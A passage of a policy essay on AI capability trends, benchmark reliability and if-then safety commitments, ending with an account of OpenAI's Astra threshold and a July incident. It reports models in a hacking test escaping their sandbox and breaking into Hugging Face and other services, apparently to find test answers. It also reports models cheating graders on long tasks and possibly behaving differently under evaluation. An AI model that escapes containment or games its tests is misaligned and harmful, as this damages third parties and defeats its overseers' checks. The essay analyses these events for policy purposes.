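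The next models matched or exceeded that pace. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR (2026) gives a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the old pace of one doubling every 207 days, GPT-5's time horizon would have grown to about four hours and 12 minutes by February 2026. METR had enlarged its task suite in between, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the models.

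In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the trend implied. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this guess already seemed much too conservative. In April Mythos reached the limit of METR's suite.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time for the period after 2023 as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. This does not overlap with the interval for the long-run estimate, which was 166 to 240 days for 2019 to early 2025. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it might not extend beyond programming and mathematics. In November 2026 METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant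 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the result in its title, which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Three other series also rose steeply. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and the newsletter Understanding AI tracked its scores up to April 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic published the latest score in November 2026.

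| Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 2 h 17 min (August 2025) | about 12 h (February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, revised version) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

People who inferred from GPT-5 that AI progress had stalled were wrong on all of these measures. The Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence, because it is not mainly a programming test and human judges grade the work. FrontierMath Tier 4 is now saturated, so officials can learn little from it about progress in 2027.

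Whether progress sped up again in 2026 is less certain. METR examined Anthropic from the inside from August to October. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that the company's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's earlier progress had been comparatively slow, which makes any later speed-up look larger. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

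### Slopes, single values and missing values

A doubling time is much more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better professionals, a possible bias that the check could not cover.

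Single time-horizon estimates are especially unreliable near the top of the task suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to seven hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems. METR also recalculated the time horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though these hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the estimate at the long end.

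Models can also cheat by exploiting a fault in the grading instead of doing the work. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

The figures also arrive late. METR needs at least a week or two for one evaluation and does not test every model. By February 2026, METR (2026) described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and results from the replacement suite came out in November. During those nine months, Anthropic announced Mythos and the White House began to reconsider its policy. An official relying on time horizons would have had the poorest data when decisions were most urgent.

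### From benchmarks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. Companies can train models by trial and error on such tasks, which may make progress on them unusually fast. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar time horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. The trends in those fields were also exponential.

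METR has studied how tests differ from ordinary programming. In its 2025 trial of 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in large open-source projects, AI tools slowed the work by 19 per cent. METR then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two such projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, for example, and needed 20 to 30 minutes of further work on average.

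Later evidence is more favourable to AI. In February 2026 METR reported that developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers had excluded tasks they refused to do without AI. On code quality, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) notes that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

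The new suite includes tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

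Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on their models' performance on the companies' own research tasks. Naam extrapolated METR's time horizons to recent models using Epoch AI's index. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

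A gap of that size is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of which jobs AI can do. The gap alone does not refute the trend, because real time horizons that were always a thirty-third of the measured ones would double just as often. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation. If the gap continues to widen, METR's doubling time will overstate progress in real work. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish whether it will, and the Remote Labor Index, which also consists of real work, suggests the opposite.

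### What happens when a rule depends on the measure

Until now, developers have wanted high scores because they attract customers and investors. Some may have tuned their models to the tests, and METR lists this among the possible reasons why its estimate for Anthropic is too high. If a high score brought a legal duty, a developer would have a reason to want a low one. It could report results from a weak setup, or train a model to do badly on the relevant test. Published scores could then go from being too high to being too low when the law took effect, and an analyst might mistake the change for a slowdown in AI progress.

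Anthropic has already tried tying a duty to a rate of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety framework, which Anthropic crosses if its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, and the estimate depends on the earlier period used for comparison, so it cannot be used to determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

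The cause is even harder to establish. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, some of them put the speed-up as high as twelvefold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were adding eight times as much code per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates their productivity. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

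The public also couldn't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this redaction. News reports then dropped some of METR's qualifications. A summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, but METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks.

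### How a trend can enter law

Forecasts of when dangerous models will arrive are too uncertain to determine the year in which a statute's duties begin. According to METR, changing one poorly known assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about how fast doubling times shrink, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. It is safer for legislators to use the measured trend to decide how often to revise a rule.

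SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to act on them. If time horizons double every 129 days, they grow about sevenfold between annual reviews. With a doubling time of 207 days they grow 3.4-fold, and with one of two years they would grow by only 40 per cent. An annual review is therefore slow for the recent pace, but it would do little harm if progress stalled.

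The European Union's AI Act allows faster changes. It directs the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when better algorithms or more efficient chips require it. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can block an amendment. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model based on its capabilities, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such a model.

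The main argument for letting a regulator move a rule's thresholds is speed. But a developer needs to know which rules will apply before it starts an expensive training run, and elected legislators may not want officials to widen a law by themselves. A legislature could partly meet these objections by fixing in advance which measures the regulator must consult and how far it may move a threshold. The regulator should also be able to relax a rule, because people who say that policy should follow the trend are inconsistent if they accept only revisions that make rules stricter.

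Policy based on measured trends also needs organisations that can do the measuring. METR, a private non-profit, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the Anthropic study. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation relies on developers agreeing to give it access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself.

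Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to report how much AI is speeding up their own research. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider. A specific reporting duty would need a definition, and Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. METR's study suggests that a regulator could request test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and interviews. A regulator that received this information in confidence could check it without disclosing it to competitors.

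### A flat average and a sudden jump

Suppose an index gives equal weight to 20 skills. A new model scores 60 points higher than the last one at finding flaws in software, 20 points lower on each of three other skills, and the same on the remaining 16. The average does not change. An official who watched only the average would see a disappointing model and might postpone a rule just when it became necessary. Epoch AI's method has the same weakness, because it reduces each model to a single number and treats an unusual result on one test largely as noise.

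Mythos was a real but milder case. On Anthropic's version of the index, it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives three possible explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, and a real acceleration partly caused by AI itself. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, was only one point above the old trend. In April, an analyst had good reason to doubt that the rate of progress had changed, but no reason to doubt Mythos's skill at finding software flaws.

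A rule based on average progress could also impose duties for a danger that does not yet exist. Time horizons in software could keep doubling every few months while models remained poor at a skill that the danger requires, such as guiding a person through laboratory work. The overall trend is more useful for deciding how soon to reassess the danger and how much time officials have to prepare.

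## How if-then rules work

An official who watches the trend in AI capabilities still has to decide what developers must do when a dangerous model appears. An if-then rule settles this beforehand. It has the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place", so people can agree on it even if they disagree about when a model will be able to do X. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) recommended policies of this kind on the grounds that they were politically feasible despite that disagreement. Under its proposal, strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed.

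The most detailed account is Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which explains the scheme through one long example. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the first proposals for such company policies. He discloses in the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic, and he joined the company in January 2025.

### From a threat to a duty

Karnofsky starts from a threat, a particular way a model could help cause a catastrophe. In his example, a model can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. If a widely available model could advise as well as an expert, anyone who wanted to make these weapons would have help.

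Karnofsky then defines a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. A model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests counting anything above 10 per cent as a substantial chance. The person he has in mind went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

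Testers can't directly check whether a model has this capability, because that would mean making the weapon. They can instead ask volunteers to attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some without, but such trials are slow and expensive. Testers can also have a human expert play the part of the model to learn where advice makes the most difference and whether the threat is real. The cheapest tests are sets of questions about chemistry and biology, and most of the tests that developers ran in 2024 were of this kind. A model that answers the questions badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, but good answers don't prove that it would be one.

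Because models improve between tests, Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Anthropic's 2023 policy set such a buffer in numbers. The company planned to test its models each time their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It aimed for tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous capability would appear. A model just below the trigger in one round of tests would then have at most four-sixths of the effective compute for the dangerous capability by the next round, so the company could still stop in time.

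Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer must provide two safeguards. It may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both may not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the tests triggered a warning.

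If-then rules suit only some dangers. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for threats with a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to implement, because developers can adopt easy ones right away. Six capabilities pass his provisional screening, including finding software vulnerabilities much faster and automating AI research. He also prefers capabilities that might emerge relatively soon, so choosing which ones to include requires a rough forecast.

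Many developers have adopted some version of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks, which set out what safeguards particular capabilities would call for. Amazon's framework has a threshold much like Karnofsky's. It covers a model whose "expert-level, interactive instruction" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025) would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

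### What a person who expects slow progress can accept

Karnofsky calls his example "an appealing compromise". People who think the capability is imminent can expect important safeguards soon, while people who think it is very distant can expect little more than some testing. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, makes the point more strongly. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said that people who consider the dangers remote or bogus should not be upset, because if they are correct "there are no interventions required". Written out, the reply is:

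1. The rule imposes its duties only if a model reaches the capability threshold.
2. A person who expects slow progress believes that no model will reach it for a long time, if ever.
3. So that person should expect the rule to impose no duties for a long time, if ever.
4. So the expectation of slow progress is not a reason to consider the rule burdensome.

Some proposals acknowledge that their thresholds may never be reached. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) defines a threshold for AI agents that can rapidly improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. It adds that this threshold "may never be crossed" if low-compute improvement through software alone does not happen.

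The reply removes an objection to the rule but is not a reason to adopt it. Someone certain that no model will ever meet the condition should consider the rule harmless but useless. The reason to adopt it is the chance that this person is wrong. Still, opponents who say both that dangerous models are decades away and that the rule would cripple the industry this year have to explain how both can be true.

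A badly made if-then rule can fail both people who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress. The first group may find it too burdensome, either because its condition doesn't track the danger and harmless models meet it, or because it demands a lot from developers before any model meets the condition. The second group will be unprotected if nobody competent tests for the dangerous capability, or if nobody enforces the duty that follows. An if-then rule therefore answers both groups only if its condition tracks the danger, competent people test for the capability, someone enforces the duty, and developers have to do little beforehand.

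Whether a condition tracks the danger comes down to four cases:

| | The trigger fires | The trigger does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capability present** | The duty applies when needed | Missed trigger |
| **Dangerous capability absent** | False trigger | No duty, and none needed |

A false trigger occurs when a duty applies although the dangerous capability is absent, and a missed trigger occurs when the capability is present but the duty does not apply. If the capability never arrives, every error is a false trigger. So a person who expects slow progress has good reason to care how easily the rule is triggered, while a person who expects fast progress will want it to be triggered easily. They can agree on the form of the rule and still disagree about where to set the threshold.

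Suppose, for illustration, that a false trigger wastes $1 billion on unneeded safeguards and a missed trigger causes an average loss of $19 billion. If p is the chance that a model has the capability, imposing the duty is worthwhile when 19p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 5 per cent. Among models right at 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 triggers would be false. A regulator could defend each one as a sensible precaution, but a company that had accepted the rule because it expected no triggers might well feel cheated.

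### Tests that understate ability

A poor test result is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, as METR's differing results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrated. Bengio and colleagues add that further training may bring out a capability the tests missed, and that more capable models might behave differently during evaluation. Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule a capability out completely.

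Karnofsky's remedies are to have skilled researchers try hard to get the best performance out of the model, to leave a buffer, and to prepare "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. One example is having the model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be of little use to a real attacker, but no practical test could establish this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has merely memorised the answers to similar questions, so guarding against missed triggers again produces more false ones.

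Hard tests are also becoming difficult to build. Painter described research tasks that METR had designed to take people from leading AI companies eight hours. Models did about as well as those people had after two hours, and he expected models to master tasks of that length soon. He concluded that developers would eventually have to argue that their controls prevent a model from doing harm, instead of arguing that it is unable to.

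That change need not destroy the compromise. Bengio and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on developers, who would write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. They note that making such a case is easier for a system with limited capabilities. If progress is slow, most safety cases would therefore be short, but developers would still have to write them.

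A harder problem is that there may be no clear moment when a model becomes dangerous. Karnofsky (2026), who came to this view after a year at Anthropic, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high. Anthropic had been in this zone on biological and chemical weapons for over nine months, despite running a well-resourced randomised trial. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

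This weakens the reply more than ordinary testing errors do. If the rule fires when the developer enters the grey zone, the safeguards are likely to be in time, but sceptics will see a false trigger and nobody will be able to prove them wrong. If it fires only on convincing evidence of high risk, it may fire too late. Better measurement can narrow the grey zone, but legislators will still have to choose between these options based on how much risk they will accept.

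### Costs that come before the trigger

The safeguards in Karnofsky's example take a long time to build. In 2024, users could get past the refusals of every leading model with the right pattern of dialogue, and he said there was no guarantee that researchers would solve this by any particular date. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to develop and tests give six months' warning of the dangerous capability. A company must either begin work two and a half years before the warning, or begin at the warning and later pause for two and a half years. To decide when to begin, it has to forecast when the capability might arrive, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

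Painter's own talk shows that his claim about "no interventions" is too strong. He said these policies cause companies to hire people and spend money on security now, and he counted this as one of their main benefits. This is helpful if the danger is near, but a drawback if progress is slow. Some frontier developers have fewer than 30 employees, and Painter reported a worry that one of them might have to stop all its research and put the whole team on security.

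This has two reasonable answers. A company that honestly expects a long wait can delay its spending, so the later the expected date, the lower the early cost. Some of the spending is also useful whatever happens, since strong security for model weights protects a company's most valuable property from thieves. But this second answer justifies only moderate measures. Karnofsky says that protection against the best-resourced states would be incompatible with developing AI quickly in the near term. He now favours ambitious but achievable goals, because goals far out of reach led people either to gamble on unlikely solutions or to hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

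If AI progress is slow, an if-then rule imposes little burden as long as its tests are inexpensive and its safeguards can be built quickly or are worth having anyway. Only some rules meet these conditions.

### Conditions that move or settle nothing

People may also change a threshold when a model gets close to it. *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people argue about definitions after a capability has arrived and the model is already in use. In a comment, its author compares this to reservoir managers who keep moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign further down. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" within Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring otherwise could have required a pause. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. In *Anthropic’s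 RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for automated AI research with a single one and dropped its commitment to pause.

Defenders of thresholds reply that people break most rules at some point. One commenter on the LessWrong post said that giving up on red lines because companies had ignored them would be like abolishing criminal law because someone had committed a murder. The comparison supports red lines only if someone enforces them, and the post's author agreed that lines are worth drawing in that case. Karnofsky argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change all policies. Early thresholds rest on guesses, and some will be wrong. A law could allow for this by letting an independent body revise a threshold, while keeping the old one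 in force for any model that has already reached it.

If a condition is vague, people can dispute whether a model has met it without anyone changing the wording. The companies' 2024 frameworks used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Karnofsky explains that this did little harm at first because models did so badly on easy tests that they fell short on almost any reading of the words. Once models pass the easy tests, whether they meet the condition depends on how the phrase is read. Amazon's wording is open to the same dispute because it doesn't define "reliably" with a number.

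The safeguards can be vague as well. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's framework never defines the safeguards it would require at its critical threshold. The critique suggests a more concrete condition, based on the roughly two months that a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A more precise condition like this is easier to check and leaves less room for argument over whether a model has met it, but it risks tracking the wrong thing, since a model might write good papers without being able to improve itself.

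Most of these difficulties are worse when developers judge themselves. Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. He hoped companies would try out the methods, outside auditors would follow, and governments could start writing proven practices into law in perhaps two years. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) likewise recommended that regulators begin by overseeing companies' own policies, because outsiders knew too little to write detailed requirements. By February 2026 laws had begun to require safety frameworks, but Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. Anyone who gives the reply in its full form is therefore defending a kind of law that hardly exists yet.

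Without such a law, competition weakens the duty, because a careless company may overtake a careful one that pauses. Early proposals included an escape clause for this case, which let a developer continue if it told the authorities that the risks were already unacceptable and pressed them to intervene. The clause is understandable for a company acting alone, but it makes the "then" part of the commitment depend on what rivals do. A law that binds every developer in a country removes much of this problem, but it doesn't bind rivals abroad.

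### Conditions that people might have written in 2020

The short post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* applies if-then rules in hindsight, asking what conditions for a pause someone might have written in 2020. It suggests three: AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, it breaks out of containment in a toy example, and it acts as an agent to some degree. Models have since done all of these or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards. It argues that whether a model fully met a condition doesn't matter, because people should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

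The post quotes nobody who wrote these conditions in 2020, and anyone choosing conditions afterwards can pick ones that models have already met. The conditions are also poor by Karnofsky's standards, because "some degree of agentic capabilities" is not a threat and an escape from a toy environment does no damage. The condition about deception is harder to dismiss, because many people did regard deceptive AI as a sign of serious danger.

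The compromise may still fail, because a sceptic can easily accept a condition that they expect no model to meet. When a model meets it, they can decide that it was never a good sign of danger, and sometimes they will be right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, that AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. They advise officials to use such indicators to structure continuing assessment rather than commit to automatic responses.

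No law attached a duty to passing an examination, so the lack of a response in that history does not show that officials would have ignored such a duty. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in the month the RAND report came out, did lead the White House to reconsider its policy, but officials had to improvise because they had not agreed on a response in advance.

### Forecasts and general preparation

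If-then rules let a government prepare for dangerous AI without predicting when it will arrive, though picking thresholds and scheduling safeguards still requires rough forecasting. Forecasts of the arrival date are too unstable to plan around. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The same respondents put the full automation of work at 2116, although the two questions sound similar.

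*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends another approach, in which governments build abilities that would help in many possible crises. It notes that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms. Under the proposed method, planners start with a wide range of scenarios and work out what the state would have to do in each. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency was responsible and what legal power could be used to shut it down.

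In a pilot, the researchers assessed 13 of 65 such government abilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. Each judgement rested on at most two ratings, and the researchers consider the ranking tentative. If a larger study confirmed it, governments could start building those abilities without first agreeing on timelines or where to set a threshold.

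General preparation works better when nobody can say which capability will be dangerous, because a specific trigger is then most likely to miss it. But an if-then rule obliges a developer to secure its model, which general preparation does not. Mengesha and colleagues see the need for both, since published thresholds differ between developers and there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Sarma and colleagues also want security policy to respond to demonstrated capabilities, and want governments to build the means of testing for them on the assumption that the shorter plausible timelines are right. They argue that building testing capacity too early is a much smaller mistake than being caught unprepared. A person who expects slow progress and accepts an if-then rule should therefore also expect to help pay for testing, even if it never finds anything.

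## What companies did when trigger conditions were met

Most of the evidence on whether companies follow conditional rules comes from their own safety frameworks, because almost no law requires developers to pause when a model gains a dangerous capability. Between May 2025 and September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached several thresholds that the companies had published beforehand. Both companies added safeguards when this happened, and OpenAI also delayed some of its work. But Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind, before ever pausing.

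### The first activations

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to require Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Evaluators had found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The protections included automatic filters for dangerous requests, controls on who could use the model without those filters, and stronger security.

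Earlier that month, Anthropic had made the security standard slightly easier to meet. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it was meant to stop. An amendment of 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the revision minor, but it narrowed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

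In June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

These were fairly easy tests of if-then rules. The companies could add safeguards they already knew how to build and then release their models, which was much less of a burden than a long pause would have been.

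### Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it covers. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

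- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high", and a model reached it about 16 months later.

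On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to slow one of its own models over cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

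On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of smaller jobs involving Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring a model took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it.

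The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI also said its safeguards were now good enough for release.

Users would also face some disruption. OpenAI planned to initially limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* pointed out that this would hinder some organisations trying to find and fix their own security flaws.

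OpenAI never formally applied the instruction to halt development. On 7 August it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical. It made that decision 25 days later and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post. Some work on Astra continued throughout. The instruction required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, although other parts of the framework require working safeguards during development.

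To its credit, OpenAI began to restrict Astra while it was still in Karnofsky's grey zone, without convincing evidence that the risk was high. A company looking for an excuse to delay could have kept testing for another three weeks without changing anything.

But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. Under the framework, a group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders had little basis for checking the verdict of 1 September. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get around its refusals. About one request in 12 got past that safeguard, and the public had to trust OpenAI's judgement that the others would stop enough of those.

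### The threshold and the Hugging Face incident

In the Astra case, OpenAI was responding to an accident as well as to the threshold, so the case doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. In July, during a test of its models' hacking ability, several escaped from a closed environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools, apparently to find the test answers. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the test. The models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

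Astra was not among these models, which makes it possible to attribute some of OpenAI's measures to one cause or the other.

| Measure | Cause, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| July pause in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident, in the post of 1 September; both causes, in the post of 18 August |
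| Hold on the largest planned training run | Both causes |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Critical threshold |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools | Critical threshold |

The threshold changed how OpenAI acted, since the last two measures applied specifically to Astra. But the two-week pause, which attracted the most attention, followed an accident that had already harmed another company. Nobody can tell from these events whether OpenAI would have stopped that training because of test results alone. The company stressed that it was not simply reacting to the breach, but it had an obvious interest in presenting the changes as planned.

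The incident also showed that a rule triggered only by greater capability does little about carelessness with the models a company already has. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High, which is below its Critical threshold. The models did damage because OpenAI had removed their normal restrictions and put them in an environment that was less isolated than the company believed. In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state officials blamed OpenAI for failing to confirm that the environment was secure.

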